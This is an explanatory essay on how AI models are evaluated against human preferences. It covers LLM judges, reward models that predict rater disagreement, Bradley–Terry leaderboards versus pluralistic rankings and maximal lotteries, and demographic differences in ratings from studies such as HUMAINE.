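Judges can differ widely from divided readers when comparing creative writing. In the story experiment, a group of Llama and Qwen judges chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a judge that always matched a 55% majority would also choose the same side every time. But the judges went against the readers' majority when DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was compared with DeepSeek-V3. They chose R1 in 95% of pairs, while readers gave it only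 42.9% of their votes. Most of the judges were Llama models from 2024, though a Qwen model from 2026 showed the same lean.

Judges may also side with some people more than others, as Jha found when they leaned towards crowd workers. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 23 open-weight judges on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and found that they tended to agree with White, college-educated raters.

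Automatic judges can also be inconsistent, like a person who rates "Hello" at 10 and then 100. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most consistent model changed about a quarter of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. When Jha changed only the format in which a judge had to write its verdict, the verdict stayed the same on just 47.2% of 500 items.

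Running a judge twice helps distinguish random variation from lasting differences between judges, as it does with people. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated runs of the same judge agreed about 86% of the time, while different judges agreed about 76% of the time. The additional disagreement between judges reflects differences between the models, which rerunning a single judge can't reveal.

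A panel of different models might help to find disputed items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people who had labelled texts. The models' average agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones, and the models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people. But a panel is a poor way to measure how people divide. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), the votes of 32 models on whether one sentence follows from another matched the spread of human opinion only about as well as the votes of two to four people would.

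### Predicting a spread of scores

Another way to find disputed items is to train a reward model to predict disagreement. Ordinary reward models, which give each answer a single score, work badly for this. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a winner, and still by 1.34 points when raters had strong preferences on both sides.

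They therefore trained a model to predict two numbers for each answer: an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how far people's scores spread around it. The difference between the scores of answers A and B then follows a bell curve with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is higher when people tend to judge the two answers alike. During training, Zhang and colleagues estimated ρ from the share of raters who called the pair a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 points either way counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 points or more as a strong preference. The table shows two pairs whose answers have equal average scores.

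| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference for either answer | Strong preference for either answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 10% | Almost none |
| 2.0 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

An ordinary reward model would treat both pairs as ties. The new model can predict that people barely care about the first pair and disagree sharply about the second.

Another version predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5, then multiplies the probabilities of a 1 and a 5 to estimate how divisive an answer is. An answer with a 30% chance of a 1 and a 30% chance of a 5 gets 0.09, while one with a 5% chance of a 1 and a 60% chance of a 5 gets 0.03.

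Zhang and colleagues tested how reliably each of these models ranked strongly diverging pairs above the others. They used AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diverging pair above a random non-diverging one. Guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The version with averages and spreads scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the version that predicts each score reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both versions improve on ordinary reward models but still detect diverging pairs poorly.

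### Removing divisive prompts

Zhang and colleagues used the last of these models to score five leading models' answers to each of WildBench's 1,024 prompts. They averaged the results for each prompt and read the 50 prompts that came out as most divisive. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and eight were unclear requests.

WildBench's own judge preferred the complying answer for all 21 prompts in the first group. In six of the unclear cases, one of the models had asked the user for clarification, and that model lost five times. No panel of people voted on these prompts, so the claim that they divide people rests on the detector and the researchers' reading. The result is consistent with the 68% on MultiPref, where people did disagree. The bias towards complying is therefore probably real, but the finding that WildBench's judge always prefers the complying answer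 is based on only 21 prompts.

Zhang and colleagues propose that benchmarks of general ability should keep only prompts on which people largely agree. Their detector would flag the others for the curators to review and remove, so that models would not be unfairly penalized for refusing them. The 21 prompts are about 2% of WildBench, so a model that refused all of them and lost every time, when it might have won half, would lose about one percentage point of its win rate. That is roughly the gap between first and second place on Arena in November.

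The detector isn't accurate enough to do this without careful review. Suppose 15% of the pairs in a set diverge, and a curator removes the 15% that the detector ranks as most suspicious. If the detector's scores for diverging and other pairs form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.648 means the detector catches only about 27% of the diverging pairs. Their share of the set falls from 15% to about 13%, and most of the removed pairs did not diverge. Averaging over five answers may improve accuracy, and the detector seems to do better with the few most extreme prompts.

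Disagreement also depends partly on the answers. Raters may have disagreed on the question about necklaces because one answer was nearly seven times as long as the other. They might have agreed if both answers had been 60 words long, so a prompt that looks divisive with this year's models could be a good test of next year's.

The larger problem with removing divisive requests is that the score no longer measures how models handle them. If 1,000 users each send one request, 800 of the requests might have an answer that everyone likes, while the other 200 divide users evenly. A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies 900 users, while one that adapts to each user satisfies all 1,000. Without the 200 divisive requests, both score 100%. Removing them avoids penalizing the adaptive model, as majority labels would, but it also lets developers handle those requests however they like without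 affecting their scores. For example, a model could refuse every question about disciplining pets, or answer all of them in detail.

The harm from dropping prompts that raters disagreed on depends on why they disagreed. Dropping "Hello" does little harm if people don't stand by their own ratings of the reply, but dropping a request on which they hold stable, opposing views removes a question that matters to them. Before deleting anything, curators could check for this difference by asking three of the original raters to vote again on each of 50 flagged prompts. These 150 votes would be too few to judge each prompt separately, but enough to estimate how often raters repeat their votes on such prompts to within about eight percentage points.

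## Combining votes into one ranking

A platform that keeps every prompt and vote must still turn the votes into a ranking. Arena does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single score. This method can rank an AI model second even when most voters prefer it to each of its rivals.

### Ranking by total wins

Suppose five people compare three models, a, b and c. Three people rank them a, b, c from best to worst, and two rank them b, c, a. Each person votes once on each pair.

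| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| a against b | 3 to 2 |
| a against c | 3 to 2 |
| b against c | 5 to 0 |

A majority prefers *a* to both of its rivals, but the Bradley–Terry ranking puts *b* first because *b* has seven wins in total and *a* has six.

This follows from the way the program fits the scores. The best-fitting scores are those at which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With n votes on every pair, the condition for model i is

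wins of i = n × Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

where the sum runs over all the other models j. A higher score raises the predicted chance of beating every opponent, so a model with more wins must have a higher score. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give a full proof and trace the result to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which applies it to learning from people with different preferences. Ranking by total wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count.

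In the example, b's fitted score is about 53 points higher than a's on Arena's scale. This gives b a predicted 58% chance of beating a, although a won 60% of their comparisons. Each model has only one score, so b's 5–0 win over c also raises b's predicted chance of beating a.

The result assumes equal numbers of votes on every pair. Arena's published method corrects for uneven numbers by giving each vote on a rarely compared pair more weight, so that all pairs count equally. If every pair has been compared, the ranking then follows each model's average win rate against all the others. The University of Michigan (2025) reports that different ranking methods, and different ways of implementing them, can give different results from the same crowdsourced votes.

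Counting total wins can be defended. Two of the five people like a least and nobody likes b least, so b is arguably the better compromise. The rule also favours the minority here, since b is the first choice of the two people the majority would outvote.

Its weakness is that the winner depends on c, which nobody ranks first. Without c on the leaderboard, a beats b by 3 votes to 2. All five people rank c directly below b, as they might if c were a slightly worse version of b from the same company. Releasing c would then move b from second place to first without improving b or changing anyone's preferences between a and b.

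Submitting extra versions of a model can help a company even when all voters have the same preferences, because each copy gets another chance at a lucky run of votes. In simulations that Hays and colleagues based on Arena data, adding one copy raised some models about eight places on specialised leaderboards, such as the one for coding.

### Two populations with the same results

Pairwise results also leave out how one person's preferences relate to each other. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, shows this with six models and two imaginary populations.

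| Population | Share of users | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | a b c d e f |
| First | 40% | f e d c b a |
| Second | 10% each | a b c f d e; c b d f e a; c d a f b e; a e b f d c; b e d f a c; a d e f c b; a d e f b c; b c e f a d; b c e f d a; a c d f e b |

In both populations, for each pair of models, 60% of users prefer the one whose letter comes earlier in the alphabet and 40% prefer the other. The average win rates are therefore the same in both populations, falling from 60% for a to 40% for f, and Bradley–Terry ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f both times.

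Now suppose each user tries the top three models. In the second population, everyone finds their favourite, which is a for 50% of users, b for 30% and c for 20%. In the first population, 60% find their favourite. The other 40%, whose favourite, f, is ranked last, see only their three least preferred models.

More votes would not reveal the difference between the two populations. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the range of places it could hold within the margins of error. With enough votes, the spread would shrink to a single place in both populations, and readers might take that for agreement among users.

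Splits of about this size are realistic. Hays and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Arena's top model had a win rate of only 58% against the model in 20th place.

Several votes from the same person would distinguish the two populations, because everyone who prefers f to a also prefers e to b in the first population, and nobody does in the second. A platform can't detect this difference if it collects only one vote per person or doesn't record which votes came from the same person.

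### Local stability

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* proposes a test for whether a ranking leaves out a large group of users. A set of k models is locally stable if there is no model outside the set that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model in it. The threshold is 1/k because dividing k places equally among users gives one place to each 1/k of them. A ranking passes if, for every k, its top k models are locally stable.

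In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to everything above it on the Bradley–Terry ranking. The limit falls as the list grows:

| Models at the top | Users who prefer f to all of them | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 40% | 100% |
| a, b | 40% | 50% |
| a, b, c | 40% | 33% |
| a, b, c, d | 40% | 25% |
| a, b, c, d, e | 40% | 20% |

The ranking fails from the third row on. Moving f up to second or third place fixes this. The original ranking passes in the second population because its top three already include everyone's favourite.

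Under local stability, any users who agree on an excluded model count as a group, whether they share a language, an occupation or just a dislike of long answers, so nobody has to define the groups in advance. But the test protects only large groups. Users who make up 2% of the total have no guarantee on a list of 50 models or fewer. They must also agree on the same model, so a 40% minority has no protection if its members each want a different one.

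The test doesn't require larger groups to get more places either. In the first population, the order a, f, b, c, d, e passes, although a group with 40% of users might expect two of the top five places. The paper considers a stricter rule under which a group's places grow with its size, but proves that a platform can't reliably check this rule for a list of k models, even if each user ranks k models at once.

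### Building a stable ranking

The paper's algorithm fills the list in rounds, each time concentrating on the users whom earlier rounds served badly:

1. It samples users and asks them to compare models.
2. It works out a set of possible short lists, each with a probability, so that a short list drawn at random represents the sampled users well.
3. It keeps the short list that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user counts as satisfied if they like that list at least as much as roughly a quarter of the lists the algorithm might have drawn.
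4. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process with the rest.

The first round fills about half of the places, the second about a quarter, and so on. Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users unsatisfied, so few are unsatisfied by the end.

This produces an unordered set of k models. To get a ranking, one version of the method builds sets of one, two, four and eight models and joins them, leaving out repeats. Another version adds one model per round. In the first population, once a has satisfied the 60%, the second version looks for a model that suits the remaining 40%, so it picks f.

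The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the test. For a set of k models, the paper proves that at most about 16/k of users will prefer the same excluded model. For a ranking built by doubling, the bound is about 64/k. With 20 models, the ranking bound is more than 100% of users and so guarantees nothing, which leaves simulations as the practical case for the method.

### The simulation with Arena's categories

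The researchers simulated users because their algorithm has to choose which models each user compares, so it couldn't run on Arena's existing votes. They calculated a Bradley–Terry ranking of the top 20 models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories in a public release of LMArena data. Each simulated user belonged to one category and had a ranking that varied randomly around that category's ranking.

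A dispersion setting controlled how far users' rankings varied from their category's ranking. The probability of a user's ranking was multiplied by this setting once for each pair of models it ordered differently from the category's ranking. At 0.1, most users stayed close to their category's ranking, while at 0.9 their rankings were nearly random.

At a dispersion of 0.1, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five models. More than 25% of the simulated users preferred one excluded model to all of the top four, and more than 20% preferred one to all of the top five. At 0.5, the ranking failed only for the top five. At 0.9, it passed for every list length because users' tastes were too scattered to form large groups. Both versions of the new method passed for every list length at all three dispersions.

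Too little data can't explain the failures, since the Bradley–Terry ranking used every possible comparison from 100,000 simulated users. But the failures may matter less than they appear to. The excluded model was almost certainly the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Bradley–Terry ranked sixth overall even though it led two categories that together supplied 30% of the users. In one of those categories, users' typical second choice was the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first. In the other, it was ChatGPT-4o, which ranked second.

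These users would therefore have found their second choice at or near the top of the list. Local stability depends only on the order of each person's preferences, so a slight liking for an older version of the same model counts as much as a strong need for something different. In sample runs at this setting, the new method moved the preview to second or third place. That makes the ranking stable but does little for a user who wants an alternative to Gemini.

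The simulation is good evidence that Bradley–Terry can fail the test with realistic differences between kinds of request. It is weak evidence about people, because each simulated user cares about only one kind of request and a real person may care about several.

### Five rankings from real votes

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 real Arena votes that named a winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Roughly 70% of these votes cancelled out, meaning that each could be paired with an opposite vote on the same two models. This can happen without deep division among voters, because any pair of models that splits the vote 65 to 35 produces the same rate, even if every voter has the same slight preference and each vote is partly random.

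To look for groups behind the disagreement, they fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings, nearly all for particular languages, language families, tasks or combinations of these. They then searched for a few rankings that together cover most of the votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65%. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the single overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

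The comparison greatly favours the five rankings because a vote counts as covered if any one of them predicted it, even if different rankings predicted different votes by the same person. A ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote between models with clearly different scores. Five independent rankings that each confidently picked the right winner half the time would cover about 97% of votes (1 − 0.5⁵).

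Many of the small groups' rankings probably exaggerate the differences between models. A group needed only 50 votes, enough for each of the 52 models to appear about twice, and a model that won both times would get an extreme score. Moondra and colleagues also tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them. The 96% is therefore not evidence that Arena's users fall into five types.

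Rankings built from votes in a single language separated the models more sharply than rankings built from random sets of votes, which is their clearest evidence for group differences. This suggests real agreement among people who write in the same language, provided the random sets were as small as the language sets.

They also chose six models that covered twice as many votes as the overall top six. Each vote compares only two models, so they had to guess the voter's opinion of the rest from the group rankings that predicted the vote. The result plausibly suggests that the overall top six are too similar, but the factor of two depends heavily on those guesses.

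### Maximal lotteries

A platform can also give up ranking altogether and publish a set of winners. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* builds on a voting method from the 1960s that gives each model a probability. For each pair of models, let the margin be

M_ij = (wins of i over j − wins of j over i) / comparisons between i and j

so a 60 to 40 split gives a margin of 0.2. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p_i, adding up to 1, such that for every rival j

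Σ p_i × M_ij ≥ 0

In other words, a model drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half the time on average, whichever rival it meets.

If one model beats each of the others in a majority vote, a maximal lottery gives it a probability of 100%. In the example with five voters, the lottery therefore chooses a rather than b. A company also can't gain by releasing copies of its model, because identical copies split the original's probability.

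But a maximal lottery uses the same pairwise results as Bradley–Terry, so it can't distinguish the two populations of six-model users. It selects model a with 100% probability in both, and 40% of users in the first population like that model least.

Several models can share the probability when majorities form a circle. The paper gives a small invented example with English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users. Every majority is 80 to 20:

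| Pair | English speakers prefer | Spanish speakers prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | Model 1 | Model 1 |
| Models 2 and 3 | Model 2 | Model 2 |
| Models 1 and 3 | Model 1 | Model 3 |

The maximal lottery for English speakers gives model 1 a probability of 100%. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, so no model beats both of the others, and each gets a probability of one third.

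Pooling the votes makes the outcome very sensitive to the mix of voters. If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, model 1 beats both rivals and gets 100%. If 49% do, models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each and model 2 gets 1%. This change of two percentage points roughly halves model 1's share, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

### Robust lotteries

A robust lottery protects against shifts in the mix of users. The analyst divides the users into groups, decides which mixes of those groups are plausible, and chooses the lottery's probabilities so that its worst result against any rival, under any plausible mix, is as good as possible. If only the current mix is plausible, this is an ordinary maximal lottery, but if every mix is plausible, the lottery has to do reasonably well for each group by itself.

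For the English and Spanish speakers, the most cautious robust lottery assigns a probability of 2/3 to model 1 and 1/3 to model 2. The table shows how often a model drawn from each lottery would beat the rival that does best against that lottery. No lottery can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because a rival can always use the same probabilities.

| Lottery | Lowest win rate among English speakers | Lowest win rate among Spanish speakers |
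|---|---|---|
| Model 1 only | 50% | 20% |
| One third each | 30% | 50% |
| Two thirds model 1, one third model 2 | 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery doubles the guarantee for Spanish speakers compared with model 1 alone, but English speakers lose ten percentage points. It leaves out model 3, even though Spanish speakers prefer it to model 1, because English speakers dislike it and model 2 beats it in both groups.

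The researchers tested the method on 37,109 Arena votes from April to July 2025, grouped by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The ordinary maximal lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while robust lotteries spread it over several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

On votes not used to choose the lotteries, robust lotteries raised the win rate for the worst-served language, with what the paper calls a "modest decrease" for the best-served. The paper finds the same pattern in HUMAINE data grouped by ethnicity. Robust lotteries also appeared to overfit less to chance patterns in the data. On Arena, the ordinary lottery's overall win rate was about 6 points lower on new votes than on the votes used to choose it, while the drop for the most cautious robust lottery was only about 2 points.

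### How often languages disagree

Robust lotteries are worth using only if groups prefer different models. The paper therefore measured preference reversals, cases in which the majority in one language prefers one model and the majority in another language prefers the other. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the reversal rate was 42% to 47%. For example, Polish, Russian and Chinese users preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4, while English users preferred Opus.

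The published rates match a simple calculation. If a share q of the votes on a pair comes from languages on one side, the rate is

2 × q × (1 − q)

which is the chance that two random votes come from languages on opposite sides. For Flash and Opus, 54 votes were in English and 32 in the other three languages, so q is 0.63 and the rate is 47%. It can't go above 50%. It also ignores the size of each majority, so a language that splits 51 to 49 counts as much as one that is unanimous.

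The small number of votes is the larger problem. The comparison between Flash and Opus had only 5 Chinese votes, 10 Russian and 17 Polish, and across the five pairs no language other than English had more than 30. A majority among so few votes can easily arise by chance. The 23 models in the test form 253 pairs, and if every language's majority were a coin toss, English would disagree with all three other languages in one pair out of eight, or about 32 pairs.

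Some of these reversals are probably genuine, since real majorities aren't decided by coin toss. But the five most extreme pairs out of 253 are weak evidence of how often languages disagree. The improvement for the worst-served language is better evidence, because it appeared in votes that the researchers had not used to choose the lottery.

A reversal may also reflect a difference in quality rather than taste. A model that writes clumsy Polish will lose among Polish speakers even if they want the same kind of answer as English speakers. The distinction hardly matters to a Polish speaker choosing a model, but a developer would fix the two problems in different ways.

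### Choosing a single model

Many people consult a leaderboard to choose a single model. A hospital that wants one chatbot for its patients can't use a probability distribution over models. In the example with English and Spanish speakers, each of the three models loses 80 to 20 to some rival in at least one group, so no single model can guarantee more than 20%. Achieving the 40% guarantee requires running two models.

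The method would let such a buyer send each request to one of the two models at random and limit the average price. But a buyer who knows that a user writes in Spanish can do better by choosing a model for Spanish speakers than by choosing at random. Robust lotteries make the most sense for someone who can offer several models and doesn't know who will use them.

A locally stable ranking suits a buyer who wants a shortlist to test on their own users. It is riskier for a buyer who wants the best available substitute for the top model. If the ranking is a, f, b and model a is too expensive, a buyer who takes the next model gets f, which 60% of users like least. A platform using such a ranking would have to explain that the model in second place is not necessarily second best for the average user.

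### Groups and votes per person

An analyst using robust lotteries must decide which groups count. Language was the only group marker in Arena's data, but English speakers include novelists and programmers, who may differ from each other more than Polish speakers differ from Russian speakers. A group the analyst leaves out gets no protection, but adding a group can never raise the guarantee and may lower it for everyone else.

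The most cautious version also lets any group determine the worst case, whatever its size. In the Arena test, 2,565 Chinese votes could limit the outcome as much as 26,172 English ones. The method is working as intended if the Chinese votes reflect what Chinese speakers want, but with few votes per pair, chance can decide which group looks worst served. Analysts can reduce this risk by limiting how much weight can move between groups, for example to 10% of the total. The limit they choose determines how much the smallest groups matter.

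Local stability doesn't require choosing groups, but it needs several votes from each person. In one simulated run, the version that builds sets of doubling size used 39,080 users, half of whom answered at least 24 comparisons. The version that adds one model at a time used 74,150 users with a median of five comparisons each, and a few users answered as many as 45. Arena's early voters cast fewer than three votes each on average.

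Asking for 24 comparisons would also change who takes part. Somebody who came for help with one letter would leave, and those who finished would be people with spare time or a professional interest in AI. The ranking would represent this narrower group more fairly.

The method also assumes that a user who prefers one model to another does so on every prompt. Real votes depend on the prompt and the particular answers, and some people contradict themselves even when both are the same. A few careless votes could make the algorithm treat a satisfied user as unsatisfied and give a place to a model that nobody especially wants.

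A platform could check for hidden camps of voters without adopting either method. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes so that outsiders can audit the leaderboard. They can recalculate the scores, but they can't tell which votes came from the same person. Adding a random ID for each voter to the public votes would let researchers test whether frequent voters who prefer one unpopular model also prefer other unpopular models. But the IDs would also link each person's published prompts, which could reveal who they are. Arena might do better to run the test itself and publish the result.

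## Scores by user group and what they show about minorities

A platform that has information about its voters can publish a ranking for each user group alongside the overall one, a practice called disaggregated reporting. If enough older people have voted, for example, their ranking can show whether they prefer different models from everyone else.

### How HUMAINE works

HUMAINE is a leaderboard built to compare models' scores across user groups. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They divided participants into 22 strata of similar size, consisting of three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three American and five British political affiliations. The strata overlap, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three.

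Participants picked their own topic and talked to two unnamed models at once, with every message going to both. After at least three messages, they named the better model or a tie on five questions:

- how well the model did the task and reasoned
- its style of communication
- how smoothly it adapted to the conversation
- its trustworthiness, ethics and safety
- which model won overall

The first four questions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 qualities. Many of those ratings were correlated, so four broad questions covered most of the distinctions people made. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information and 2.4% were requests for technical help, unlike the coding-heavy prompts in many benchmarks. The most common subject was health.

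Petrova and colleagues scored the models with an extended Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties and for the rater's background. Each model has a general strength, θ, plus a small adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. If u is the sum of a model's adjustments for the rater's three groups, model A's advantage over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

and the probabilities are

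P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where ν is larger for questions that produce more ties. Suppose A is 0.1 stronger than B in general, and ν is 0.22, which gives two equal models a 10% chance of a tie. A rater whose groups need no adjustment prefers A about 50% of the time and B 41%. If A's adjustments for another rater's groups are 0.4 lower than B's, that rater prefers B by 51% to 39%.

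### Rankings by age

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places. The difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, first overall, did better with older people and led among them in both countries.

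Chance accounts for part of each shift in rank, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the strata were similar in size, so chance should have moved ranks by similar amounts on all three measures. The shift for age was about twice as large as those for ethnicity and politics, which is good evidence that age matters more than either for these models.

The reason for the age gap is less clear. Participants chose their own topics, and older people may have asked about different things, so the gap could come from the models' strengths on those topics rather than from a different taste in answers. Older people also called more comparisons a tie, 12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people care less about the qualities that separate models for younger people.

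All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and supplied the people in this study. Their conclusion that unrepresentative samples hide important differences is good for Prolific's business. They have published the data, so other researchers can check the rankings.

### Different people rating the same answers

A second study avoids the problem of differing topics by drawing everyone's material from one pool. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypes, sensitivity, helpfulness and emotional awareness (recognising how the user feels). The paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI 2026.

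The paper reports that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If 40% of women call an answer toxic, 18% lower odds means about 35% of men do. If 40% of white participants find an answer emotionally aware, 44% higher odds means about 49% of Black participants do.

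The answers were also unusual because they came from a small model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as a believer in patriarchy. This gave people plenty to disagree about, so the gaps may not be the same size for an ordinary chatbot.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on white people's ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black people's. GPT-4o-mini gave all these scores, and two experts agreed with it 85% of the time on 50 answers. The experiment shows that a model picks up the standards of the people who rated its training data. GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to the white raters', so the result doesn't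 show that Black raters' feedback makes models less emotionally aware.

### Keeping every rating in training

The same researchers tested how removing disagreement from the training data affects a model. About three people had rated each answer on a five-point scale. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained the seven models on each version, and compared the results with the untrained models.

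| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority vote for each answer | −0.158 |
| One person's rating of each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information that majority voting suppresses.

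The table only partly supports this. Averaging also leaves one label per answer and hides who disagreed, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating, probably because of the five-point scale. If three people rate an answer 1, 3 and 4, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Averaging uses all three ratings and gives 2.67, which rounds to 3. Raters differed on about 85% of the answers, so random choices may have been common.

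The amount of data also varied. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings as any method with one label per answer, while requiring unanimity left only about 260 of the 1,761 answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that how developers combine ratings affects the model, but weaker evidence that the gain comes from minority opinions.

### Whether any group is worse served

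The studies so far support some claims about minorities much better than others. A group can prefer different answers from other groups without being badly served, and two groups can disagree on many answers but still rank the models in the same order, as experts and crowd workers did on MultiPref.

| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Groups judge models or answers differently | Rank shifts by age in HUMAINE; ratings by gender and ethnicity in Ali and colleagues | Good, though many differences are small |
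| Curation changes scores or models | The five ways of combining ratings | Good for toxicity in small models |
| Some groups get worse service as a result | Very little direct evidence | Weak |

If a company follows HUMAINE's overall ranking and gives everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro, people over 55 get their favourite model, but young Americans, who put Magistral Medium first, do not. The rankings don't show how much young Americans lose. They lose almost nothing if they prefer Magistral by 51 votes to 49, but a lot if they prefer it by 70 to 30.

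Pairwise votes also don't measure how well the models serve a group. Two groups can both prefer model A to model B by 60% to 40% even though one likes both models and the other finds both useless. To find out whether a group is badly served, evaluators need to ask about each answer separately, for example whether it solved the person's problem.

Ali and colleagues asked participants how helpful each answer was. Those aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds of giving a higher helpfulness rating than those aged 18 to 30. People over 60 showed no clear difference from the youngest group, which would be surprising if age caused the lower ratings, but there were only 46 of them. All the answers came from one model that few people would choose for advice, so the result is weak evidence about whether today's chatbots serve people in their fifties badly.

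The most direct test would be to give people from each group two unnamed models, the one with the best overall score and the one their own group ranks first, and ask whether each met their needs. A curation study would add a third model, chosen with the disputed items left in the benchmark. If this were the same model as the one with the best overall score, removing those items would not have harmed users in that case.

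### Simulated minorities

Some researchers simulate small groups to avoid the cost of recruiting them. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2025) used US census data to create 1,586 imaginary people with varied backgrounds and quirks. A language model played these people and supplied 317,200 preference pairs on 3,868 prompts, or 200 pairs per person. The dataset is useful for testing whether a model can adapt to a described user. Human judges checked the role-playing, but this can't establish that real people with the same backgrounds would make the same choices, so the dataset can't show what an actual minority wants.

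*MVPBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the profiles and stated preferences of about 1,500 PRISM participants from 75 countries. GPT-4o wrote 24,020 questions to suit these participants, along with one answer that fitted each person's preferences and one that didn't. A language model then judged whether other models' answers fitted. No participant saw the questions or the answers.

Scores differ widely by country, but some countries may have had very few participants. GPT-4o scored 100% in Vietnam and 0% in Honduras, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 100% in Indonesia and 0% in Brazil. The three scores published for Argentina, 97.2%, 69.4% and 91.7%, match 35, 25 and 33 out of 36, so Argentina probably had only 36 questions. At an average of 16 questions per person, these may represent the preferences of two or three people. Liang and colleagues caution that their results describe the sample,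 not whole nations.

### The number of votes a group needs

Estimating a win rate near 50% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 384 independent votes. If a group casts 5% of the votes on a site, the site needs about 7,700 votes on a pair of models to get 384 from that group. Comparing two groups takes more votes, because with 384 from each, the margin of error on the difference between their win rates is about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 768 votes from each group.

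The 28 models in HUMAINE form 378 pairs, so getting 384 votes on every pair would take about 145,000 comparisons from each stratum. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or five to seven per pair if spread evenly. A win rate based on six votes has a margin of error of around 40 percentage points.

A model's average win rate against all the others is much easier to estimate. Each comparison counts for two models, so each model has about 130 to 190 comparisons in a stratum, which gives a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 5,400 comparisons per stratum, two to three times what HUMAINE has. A large company could afford that, but it still wouldn't be enough to separate models whose win rates differ by one or two points.

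Even Arena is small by this standard. Its 9.2 million text votes in November covered 427 models, which form about 91,000 pairs. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 100, and a group that casts 5% of the votes would account for about five of them. Arena concentrates its votes on current models, so the pairs people care about have more.

### Recruiting, weighting and pooling

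The most efficient way to get more votes from a small group is to recruit its members directly, which is called stratified recruitment. In the example, this would reduce the votes needed from 7,700 to 384, because the curators would no longer have to wait for the group's members to turn up by chance. HUMAINE's strata are similar in size for this reason, so small groups make up a much larger share of its participants than of the population.

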